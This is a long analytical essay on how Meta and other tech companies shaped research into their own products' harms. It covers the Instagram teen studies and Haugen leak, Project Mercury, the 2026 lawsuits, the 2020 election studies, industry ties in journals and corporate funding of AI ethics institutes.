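*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), the *Wall Street Journal* article that made the research famous, describes focus groups, online surveys and diary studies from 2019 and 2020. In 2021, Facebook's researchers surveyed tens of thousands of people and linked their answers to the company's records of how long they spent on Instagram and what they saw there. *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (Marsden, 2021) gives the size of three of the studies.

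| Study | Date | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive | October 2019 | 40 teenagers interviewed and 2,503 surveyed, in the US and UK | Interviews in person, eight follow-up video calls and an online survey |
| Hard Life Moments | November 2019 | 22,410 users in six countries | Survey, with further questions for people who reported a problem |
| Appearance-based Social Comparison | February 2021 | 50,590 users in ten countries | Survey |

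Hard Life Moments surveyed adults as well as teenagers. The researchers asked each person about six problems picked at random from a list of 22, which included loneliness and family stress. If someone had experienced any of the six in the past 30 days, the researchers asked about one of those in more detail, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. One slide summed up the answers as "Instagram is more likely to make things better than worse", and the next was headlined "But, we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls".

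For the Deep Dive interviews, the researchers recruited teenagers who were already struggling. They reported that "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression" and that this reaction was "unprompted and consistent across all groups". The same teenagers thought Instagram's overall effect on them was positive.

Later presentations were more negative. In March 2020 the researchers told colleagues that features of Instagram "exacerbate each other to create a perfect storm", citing the habit of sharing only the best moments and the pressure to look perfect. *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a summary of the slides by the campaign group Fairplay, quotes another line: "Users' experience of a downward spiral is exacerbated by our platform." The researchers believed that comparing oneself with others was more harmful on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat. They also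 concluded that most teenagers could manage these effects, and that enjoying the app could outweigh them.

### What Facebook told people who asked

Facebook had published some research on social comparison, but it shared little of this work, even with people who asked for it. At a congressional hearing in March 2021, lawmakers questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, about children's mental health. He replied that research he had seen suggested connecting with people through social apps could have benefits. Two months later Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

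In August two senators asked for the company's internal studies. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of them and said it kept its research confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff. Jonathan Haidt, the professor whom Meta later hoped to discredit, had visited the company's headquarters in January 2020 to hear about its efforts against bullying. He told the *Journal* that nobody suggested the company had research showing a problem.

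Executives often cited studies from the Oxford Internet Institute that found little correlation between social media use and depression. This resembles the strategy in Weatherall and colleagues' model, in which a company promotes independent results that suit it. Andrew Przybylski, who led the Oxford studies and said he had taken no money from Facebook, did not think they settled the matter. "People talk about Instagram like it's a drug," he said. "But we can't study the active ingredient."

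### The leak and the company's reply

Frances Haugen, a data scientist, left Facebook with thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American public companies, and sent redacted copies to Congress. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, 17 American news organisations later obtained the redacted copies.

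The *Journal* broke the story with its article on Instagram on 14 September 2021. Facebook's head of research replied on 26 September in a blog post, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). Three days later the company released the two 2019 slide decks, with a critical note on almost every slide. By then it had paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13, as Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* reported.

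In the hearings that followed, Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, testified on 30 September, and Haugen testified the following week (Senate Commerce Committee, 2021). Gross (2021) reported in *The Week in Internet News* that Haugen had accused the company of hiding research showing harm to some users.

Zuckerberg defended the company in a note on 5 October. That evening Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had returned two years earlier, sent him an email titled *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*. He wrote that he believed the company's leaders cared deeply about users, but that there was a "critical gap" in how they approached harm (Bejar, 2021).

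### How much could the slides show?

Facebook objected mainly that its researchers had asked people for opinions about causes. A girl who feels worse about her body might be right to blame Instagram, or she might blame it because she has heard other people do so. In its notes in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook described the methods as unfit for testing whether social media affects health. Marsden, a psychologist, agreed and called the studies opinion polls. He thought better research pointed to small effects, some of them good.

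The slide about teenage girls also omitted the fact that it described only girls who had already reported a problem with body image. If 40% of girls had such a problem, for example, one in three of those girls would be about 13% of all girls. Raychoudhury's post gives enough figures to compare girls' answers on several problems.

| Problem the girl reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
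|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32.5% |

Body image was the only one of the 12 problems on the slide that more girls said Instagram made worse than said it made better. Fewer than 150 girls answered that question, so the share who said "worse" could easily have fallen anywhere between 25% and 40% by chance. Chance would be a less plausible explanation for the gap between body image and the other problems.

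The *Journal* had also reported that 13% of British teenage users with suicidal thoughts, and 6% of American ones, traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied in its notes on the Deep Dive that this calculation left out teenagers who said that none of their problems had started on the app. In the whole survey, only 16 people had reported suicidal thoughts that began there, a share the company rounded to 1%. The correction is fair, but it doesn't make the finding trivial. About 22 million American teenagers were using Instagram every day, so a problem that affected one in a thousand of them would affect 22,000.

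Facebook also revealed that the interviewers' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. That makes it harder to accept that the teenagers complained "unprompted", though they may have done so before anyone asked.

Most of these criticisms apply equally to the research's favorable findings. If teenagers can't tell whether Instagram worsens their body image, they can't tell whether it relieves their loneliness either. Yet Raychoudhury opened the company's rebuttal with the problems that more girls said Instagram made better than worse.

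In its notes, Facebook also disagreed with its own staff about the purpose of the research. On a slide listing the study's objectives, the company wrote that, "contrary to the objectives stated", the researchers had not designed it to measure how common problems were or what caused them. It called the wording of another headline "myopic".

Senior Facebook executives reviewed the company's research on Instagram and teenagers, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. Some researchers told the *Journal* that colleagues were reluctant to hear how serious the findings were, and one former researcher said, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses." The researchers' concern does not prove that Instagram caused harm, and two researchers whom Facebook made available for interviews said that causes were unclear and some samples small. But executives had heard a specific warning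 about girls and body image while they were giving the public general reassurance.

Both slide decks that Facebook annotated were from 2019. The company's complaints about small samples, of 40 interviews and 150 girls, do not apply to the 2021 survey of 50,590 people. But even a survey that large could not establish whether Instagram made teenagers unhappy, because teenagers who are unhappy for other reasons may spend more time on Instagram or look at different things there.

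In an experiment called Project Daisy, Facebook hid the number of "likes" on posts, because teenagers in focus groups had said the counts made them anxious. Hiding the counts did not improve overall well-being. The company nevertheless offered the change to all users in May 2021, after executives argued that parents and the press would see it as "a strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users". Mosseri did acknowledge publicly that the change made little difference to how people felt.

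### Virtual reality and the lawyers

In 2025 six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents about the company's later research, some of it on children who use its virtual-reality headsets. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, answered senators' written questions that September (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He wrote that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. He says they rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and edited the results of nearly every report he wrote.

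Sattizahn's team found that virtual reality caused emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women. He says a company lawyer then told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. When he objected, the lawyer allegedly replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." If his account is accurate, this was a simple form of design bias, since a survey cannot detect distress without questions about it. The alleged instruction also resembles the Brown & Williamson lawyer's advice to the firm's sister companies to "cease producing information".

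Meta denied that lawyers edited results or could approve or reject studies. It said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022 and had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. A spokeswoman said the researchers had stitched documents together to fit "a predetermined and false narrative".

The most serious dispute concerns an interview in which researchers were told that a child under 13 had been sexually harmed. Sattizahn says Meta erased the record. Meta answered that privacy laws require it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn replies that the team never interviewed the child or recorded anything that could identify the child, and that the mother had consented. If he is right, Meta's explanation fails, but outsiders can no longer check the records he describes.

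The figure of 180 studies is good evidence that Meta did not stop looking, but it does little to rebut Sattizahn, who says that the whistle-blowers did many of those studies themselves, under restrictions that kept the worst findings out.

### Project Mercury

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes internal documents that school districts obtained for a case against several platforms. The documents cover an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that tested for a causal effect more directly. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who quit for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results.

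Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the study was a failed pilot. According to Legal Reader, he explained that Meta had designed it to overcome "expectation effects" and stopped when it did not. Someone who has heard that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better after quitting because they expected to. Drug researchers deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo, but participants in a study of quitting Facebook know whether they have quit.

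Some staff rejected the explanation at the time. "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison," one wrote, according to Firstpost. Fast Company reports that another compared Meta's silence to that of cigarette makers who had studied their product, learned it was harmful and kept "that info to themselves".

Stone's scientific point is sound, and one week-long pilot would not have shown that Facebook causes depression. But Meta could have published the result and explained its weakness, as academics who run such experiments have to. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that short breaks can also make a platform look safer than it is, because harm that built up over years may not disappear in a few weeks. We cannot know whether Meta would have continued if the people who quit had felt worse. The same doubt applies to the sugar industry's Project 259, whose sponsor also stopped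 funding it after an unwelcome early result.

The court filing also states that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to the Reuters report in Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. That answer could have been literally true if the pilot really failed. Project Mercury also tested Facebook, not Instagram, so it could not have confirmed the finding about girls and body image, but members of Congress would probably still have wanted to know about the project.

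### The 2026 trials

Two juries decided against Meta in March 2026. One, in New Mexico, ordered it to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Meta said it would appeal and that it had been open about the difficulty of finding and removing harmful content.

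A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

Béjar testified in the states' case in Oakland, which ended in the $17 billion settlement, that he had worked on internal surveys of how often users came across bullying, self-harm and violence. Meta did not publish the results. Instead, it published estimates of how much content broke its rules, which leave out posts that upset teenagers without breaking any rule. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) quotes his view that this created "a false impression of safety".

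Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). In a statement quoted by The Journal, the company said it had "partnered with state attorneys general to set a new industry standard". The agreement did not cover claims by individuals or school districts. In October Meta also settled with a teenager during a trial over whether Instagram and Facebook had damaged her mental health (*Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, Claims Journal, 2026).

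These outcomes are stronger evidence about Meta's legal position than about teenagers in general. Jurors decide whether a company is liable to the people suing it, and a company may settle a case it thinks it could win. The California Attorney General lists a ban on showing "like" counts to users under 18 among the settlement's protections, although Project Daisy had found that hiding the counts did not improve well-being.

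### Does exposing research teach companies not to look?

In an October 2021 note, *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg warned that attacking companies for studying their effects signals to them that it is "safer not to look at all". He had a point, because internal research creates records that reporters can publish and lawyers can read to a jury, and a company that never does the research can truthfully say it doesn't know about any harm. After the 2026 settlement, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. After reading that, a lawyer at another company might well advise against doing such research.

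The best evidence for Zuckerberg's prediction comes from Sattizahn, one of Meta's fiercest critics. He told senators that the company responded to Haugen's leak by locking down research and adopting policies that kept staff from gathering meaningful data on safety. His testimony doesn't excuse that response, since Meta could have chosen to publish more.

Many critics had no complaint about the research itself. Child-protection groups strongly welcomed it in an otherwise concerned letter to Zuckerberg, NSPCC's *Facebook’s approach to child protection and well-being* (2021). Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg rejects Facebook whistleblower's allegations* called Zuckerberg's point fair but said the company was rarely transparent in practice. A company that publishes its findings promptly can avoid the charge of hiding them, but someone suing over an injury could use the published study to prove that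 the company knew of the danger.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies are unusually likely to discover harm in the ordinary course of business, because their revenue depends on recording what users do. But a log of what a girl viewed does not show how she felt about her body afterwards. A company can keep the data it needs for advertising and drop the questions about mood, as Sattizahn says Meta's lawyers told him to do.

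When companies' research is voluntary, the public depends on whistleblowers like Haugen to learn the findings. IDDP's *Nobody Can See Into Facebook* (2021) describes how platforms' researchers get vast amounts of data in exchange for signing nondisclosure agreements. Lawmakers could instead require companies to study harm, to disclose what they find, or both. Each rule would give a company that fears unfavorable findings a different incentive.

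| Legal duty | The safest course for a company that fears bad news |
|---|---|
| None | Study the problem privately, or avoid it if leaks seem likely |
| To disclose findings | Avoid the problem, so that there is nothing to disclose |
| To study harm | Do the study and keep the results private |
| To study harm and disclose findings | Do the study, but choose a design unlikely to detect harm |

A duty to disclose research would, on its own, make Zuckerberg's problem worse. Adding a duty to study harms would remove the advantage of ignorance, as compulsory trials do for drug companies. Even with both duties, the company would still design the research, and the cancelled drinking trial showed how much a sponsor can gain before anyone collects data. Béjar therefore wants outsiders to measure the harm that young people experience, so that the public does not have to rely on Meta's own figures.

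The states' settlement will give an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, and the auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the figures. Scientific American reports that the settlement also creates a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. The foundation's researchers will presumably need data that only the platforms hold.

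## Company control of the data that outside researchers need

Access control is a company's power to decide who may study its product or data, and on what terms. It can matter more than funding, because a scientist who refuses a soft drink company's grant can still apply to a public agency for money and buy the drinks in a shop. In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) compare a platform's algorithms and data to the ingredients of a food or drug, but note that outsiders cannot obtain the algorithms and data.

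Outside researchers find it especially hard to get records of what people saw and to run experiments on a whole platform. The tools that platforms offered researchers mostly covered what users posted, shared or liked, so researchers studied users' behaviour more than the platform's design. Outsiders can pay a few thousand people to quit a platform, but those people still live among friends who haven't quit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare them to non-smokers in an office full of smokers. Only the company could switch off a feature for an entire city and measure the effect.

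Outside researchers have some ways around this control. In November 2025, Science Media Centre Spain published scientists' reactions to an experiment that did not need the platform's cooperation. During a US election campaign, a browser plug-in reordered volunteers' feeds as they read. But a plug-in works only for people who agree to install it, so researchers cannot use it to learn how a platform affects people outside the study.

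### Delays, threats and closed tools

In 2018 Facebook began working with Social Science One, a programme meant to give academics better access to its data. Researchers waited almost two years for the data. After they had published several papers, they learned that it left out nearly half of the users it should have covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that Facebook had done this on purpose, but researchers had no other source to check the data against. Facebook cited privacy when it restricted what academics could see, while giving private companies less restricted data for free.

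Researchers who collected data without a company's permission risked being sued. New York University's Ad Observatory gathered information from Facebook users without the company's permission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued the project, but the headline of the article they cite mentions only a "threat". X, formerly Twitter, did sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had used data collected from the site to report a rise in hate speech after Elon Musk bought it.

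Companies also closed tools they had once offered freely. In the mid-2010s most platforms let researchers download large amounts of data automatically. They cut this back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an academic's app. Meta has since shut CrowdTangle, a tool researchers and journalists used to track misinformation, and X has ended affordable access for academics. X told some researchers to delete all the X data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

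Privacy is hard to dismiss as an excuse, since an academic helped to cause the Cambridge Analytica breach. But some of the conditions companies impose distort research. Platforms typically require researchers to delete their copies of any post that has been removed from the platform. This protects people who take down their own posts, but it leaves researchers with too little of the worst material, so they will underestimate how much of it users saw.

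A company can share data with researchers and still prevent them from studying a particular question. Meta is working with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, to give four selected laboratories data on teenage users. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the laboratories may not ask for the specific content that teenagers saw, shared or responded to. Meta has studied this itself and found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. That difference does not prove harm, but the four laboratories cannot investigate it.

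Some of the project's papers will be registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. This normally prevents authors from hiding unfavourable results. It works less well if a company can analyse its own data privately and then decide which studies to propose.

### Published experiments that outsiders cannot repeat

Control over data access also protects a company's published research from scrutiny. Facebook employees reported in 2023 that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. The bans were a response to a surge in hate speech during the protests of 2020, but hate speech rose and then fell across all platforms in that period, so it might have fallen on Facebook without them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper in which Facebook reported a measure that had failed, so readers could not tell whether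 the bans were the company's first attempt or the first that seemed to work.

Twitter's research on its crowd-sourced fact-checks shows how the choice of outcome can make a product look more effective. The company measured how much less people engaged with a post after a note appeared. Suppose a false post would be shared 1,000 times without a note, 900 of them before the note appears, and the note halves the remaining 100. The note cuts sharing by 50% after it appears, but by only 5% over the life of the post.

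Universities require an ethics board to approve experiments on people. Journals often waive this requirement for companies, so companies can publish experiments that academics could not lawfully or practically repeat. One study of X's algorithm involved millions of users who had not consented.

### The 2020 election studies

The most ambitious attempt to open a platform to academics concerned the 2020 US presidential election. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Meta's researchers approached professors Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics.

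When it announced the project, Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans in advance. It also invited Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, to observe, and he spent more than 500 hours in meetings over three years. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about how Facebook and the researchers had divided control in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

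| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Choice of the two academic leaders | Meta's researchers |
| Choice of the other academics | The two leaders, from scholars already connected with Social Science One |
| Design of the experiments | The academics, though Meta could refuse |
| Handling of individual users' raw data | Meta only |
| Order in which to write the papers | Both sides, largely on Meta's advice |
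| Analysis, wording and publication | The lead academics |

Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Meta had to approve every design, while Wagner says the academics controlled the designs and Meta could refuse on legal or privacy grounds. These accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Meta also refused to let the academics test new features of their own, such as a feed built to reduce hostility between parties. They could switch off an account or reorder posts, but they could not find out whether Meta could have built something better.

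Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Disclosures published by the National Bureau of Economic Research show that several had earlier ties, such as travel paid for by Meta or grants from related companies. Refusing Meta's pay limited the academics' access to data. Researchers who want a platform's raw data often become its temporary employees, which this team refused to do. They checked computer code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but never had the users' raw data on their own machines.

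The academics also depended on Meta to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and understood that it could not have any. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team on the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

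Wagner was similarly cautious about the order of the papers. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first and had told him that these were the least likely to find large effects, but the experiments were also the quickest to analyse. The first four papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook had not ruined politics. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said they added to evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went further than the papers did, and the journal *Science* also objected.

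Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had full independence throughout. Wagner called it "independence by permission", because the academics could be independent only where Meta allowed it. For that reason, he did not think future collaborations should copy the studies, though he judged them rigorous and trustworthy.

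### Sixty-three temporary changes

One of the first four papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, so the algorithm appeared to protect users from misinformation.

During those three months Facebook made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of election fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, but warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another set of Facebook data to estimate the changes' effect. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views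 that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months.

A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency changes could matter. Suppose 10% of the newest-first feed came from untrustworthy sources, compared with 5.9% of the usual feed, a gap of 41%. If the changes had lowered the usual feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the share without them would have been 7.8% and the gap 22%. But the drop covered only the last 51 of the 91 days, so the gap without the changes would have been about 32%.

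These figures are only illustrative, because the two research groups defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the drop. The usual algorithm may well have reduced misinformation even without the emergency changes, but probably by less than the published figure.

The changes are a bigger problem for the finding about attitudes. Users with the newest-first feed did not become noticeably more or less polarised than users with the usual one. But for much of the experiment, the "usual" feed was an unusually cautious version that Facebook later withdrew, so its ordinary algorithm might have had a different effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters on factories only while someone measures their pollution. The comparison is unfair if it implies deliberate deception,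 because Facebook had an obvious reason for the changes unrelated to the research. It still describes the result accurately, since the academics were measuring something that the company could alter without telling them.

### One result, two standards of proof

Another study in the project, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when people leave the platforms. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and paid 27% of them to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the election and the rest for one week. Those who left for longer reported slightly fewer net votes for Donald Trump. Nieman Lab reports a reduction of 0.026 units, with a p-value of 0.015 and an adjusted p-value of 0.076.

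The p-value means that, if leaving Facebook had no effect on votes, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. Many researchers count any p-value below 5% as statistically significant. But someone who tests 20 outcomes that Facebook doesn't affect should expect about one p-value below 5% by chance. Researchers who test many outcomes therefore often use an adjusted value, which estimates the share of significant results that would be false alarms.

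A common method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. For example, if 0.015 were the second smallest of ten p-values, its adjusted value would be 0.015 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.075. Allcott and colleagues used a refined version of this method and required an adjusted value below 0.05, so they did not count the effect on votes as significant.

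Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared this standard with those in earlier research by the company on the benefits of its products.

| Research | Standard | Would the effect on votes count? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to well-being (2010) | p below 0.1 | Yes, at 0.015 |
| Benefits to voter turnout (2012) | p below 0.05 | Yes, at 0.015 |
| Effects on the 2020 election | Adjusted value below 0.05 | No, at 0.076 |

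The comparison shows how a company could make benefits easier to find than harms without altering any data, but it is weaker evidence that Meta did so here. The studies were years apart and had different authors, and the lead academics had the final say over the election analysis. They registered the stricter standard on 22 September 2020, before they had the data, and correcting for multiple tests is good practice. They also mentioned the effect on votes in the paper's summary, and Gentzkow called it "not tiny". A reader can reasonably treat that effect as suggestive evidence whether or not it counts as statistically significant.

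### The academics' defence

The academics' contract with Meta addressed some of the usual worries about company research by preventing Meta from blocking any result and giving the lead authors control of the text. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues also deposited data with the names removed so that others could analyse it. In their experiment on 23,377 users, they reduced the share of posts people saw from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes and could rule out all but small effects. They acknowledged that a three-month experiment could not reveal effects that had built up over years.

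González-Bailón and Lazer, who both worked on the project, defended it in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). They agreed that companies have too much power over data. But they strongly rejected other scholars' claims that the project's academics had let Meta control how they coded their variables, and that the research was part of an effort to clear the platforms of blame.

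*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that academics who rely on a platform's own categories produce findings that others cannot replicate. Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook program to guess whether each user was liberal or conservative, and they checked its guesses against what people said about their own politics. But another team could not rebuild the program or apply it to new users without Meta's help. The academics have a good answer to the charge that Meta dictated their conclusions, but they still depended on Meta for the measurements.

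### Company ties in leading journals

Social Science One's role in the election project raises the possibility of industrial selection, since Meta was working with scholars it already knew. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, published in January 2026 by Bak-Coleman and the same three colleagues, measured how common such relationships are by examining 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a tie if an author had worked for one of four companies (Meta, Google, Microsoft or X), received money from it or collaborated with its staff within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

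| Group | Number examined | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Papers (at least one author) | 295 | 49% |
| Authors | 1,210 | 21% |
| Academic editors | 80 | 34% |
| Peer reviewers whose names were public | 82 | 30% |

Readers could have identified a link to industry from the paper itself in only 20% of cases, even with authors' job titles and acknowledgments included. Formal statements of competing interests revealed a link in 13% of cases. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had an industry tie by the researchers' definition.

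Editors with ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this. In 11% of the cases these editors handled, they had recently published with people whose work they were judging. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, they concluded that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with ties. That figure assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who let journals print their names.

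Most company support went to a small group of authors. A company-year is a year in which an author received money from or collaborated with one company. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all company-years, and one author had 33, compared with an average of 1.27. Authors with three or more papers in the sample were likely to have a company tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the rest in citations, news coverage and policy documents.

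The researchers sorted the papers into five subjects. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, and scarce in work on platform dynamics, which includes how networks spread content. They were about as common as expected in work on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform dynamics group, but other scientists cited them half as often on average. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred research that attributes problems to users rather than products. It would also be expected if people who study platform dynamics can use public data and so need companies less.

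The researchers did not test whether papers with industry ties reached conclusions that suited companies, so the ties do not show that the papers were biased. They also defined ties broadly. A paper about Twitter counts if one of its authors recently wrote an unrelated paper with a Google employee, and collaboration was the most common kind of tie. Papers with many authors will often qualify by chance. If 21% of authors have ties and those authors are spread randomly across papers, 61% of papers with four authors will include at least one author with a tie.

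On the other hand, the researchers probably missed many ties, because they relied mostly on public records. When they checked editors' CVs, only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors appeared in public records. The sample also covers only prestigious journals, where company data may help authors get published. Companies may also seek out scientists who are already successful, rather than help them become so.

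The researchers disclosed their own ties, including a colleague's role in a $50,000 Meta grant, from which he received no money, and Microsoft's support for a centre where two of them work. They have not released their data because it would identify the people in it. Outsiders can check the count only by rebuilding it from public records, which is laborious but does not require a company's permission.

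## Big Tech funding of AI ethics research

In the late 2010s, several companies that ran social media platforms and were also building artificial intelligence (AI) began paying for research on its ethics. Critics accused them of "ethics washing", or claiming to act ethically to stave off regulation. Critics also charged that company money kept the subject technical, so that researchers worked on improving AI systems and seldom asked whether anyone should use them.

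Technical research on fairness can help a bank choose a program that predicts who will fail to repay a loan, but it can leave out whether banks should judge people this way. Suppose half of the 1,000 borrowers in one group will default, and 20% of the 1,000 in another. The program flags 80% of future defaulters in each group and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, so its error rates are the same for both groups. But 400 of its 500 flags are right in the first group and only 160 of 320 in the second, so a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in the second group. When the groups' default rates differ, an imperfect program generally can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

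*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies with tobacco companies. It argues that each industry spent more on academic research once public opinion had turned against it and regulation had become more likely. The timing is suggestive, but a company that had honestly recognised a problem might also have started funding research then.

### Facebook's institute in Munich

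In January 2019 Facebook pledged $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela (2019), a Facebook director, promised independent research on subjects such as safety, privacy and fairness. Facebook also offered "an industry perspective on academic research proposals" to make them more useful in practice.

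The institute's director, the business ethics professor Christoph Lütge, defended the gift in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said the institute had it in writing that it was "entirely free" to choose its research, and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. He also said the money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent professors, so the institute would be under less pressure to seek more funding. That is a fair point about the institute, but a researcher on a temporary contract soon needs another job and may not want to offend a large employer.

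That July, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government what the contract said. The science ministry replied that Facebook had set no conditions and could have no influence, but it also said it did not have the text of the contract, so it was relying on the university's word (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019).

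The German press later published parts of the contract. Facebook could stop paying after its first instalment, and the university needed Facebook's written approval to replace Lütge as director. These terms are hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance, although neither allowed Facebook to edit a paper. A sponsor that can insist on a particular director has less need to interfere later, as when the tobacco industry chose C.C. Little.

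Lütge saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation by funding research, as long as the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. He added that Facebook could not pay for the research and then ignore the findings. A good test of the arrangement would be how many of the institute's papers examined Facebook's own products, and what Facebook changed as a result.

### The Partnership on AI

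Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and develop good practice. Universities and campaign groups also joined, including some of the companies' critics. Abdalla and Abdalla quote members who complained that no non-profit had "any power in this partnership" and that the non-profits' presence served "a legitimating function".

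Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote that civil society's role was shrinking, and that it had found no evidence that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult groups like Access Now systematically. But Access Now also wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition used for mass surveillance, and acknowledged that the Partnership could not adopt its positions.

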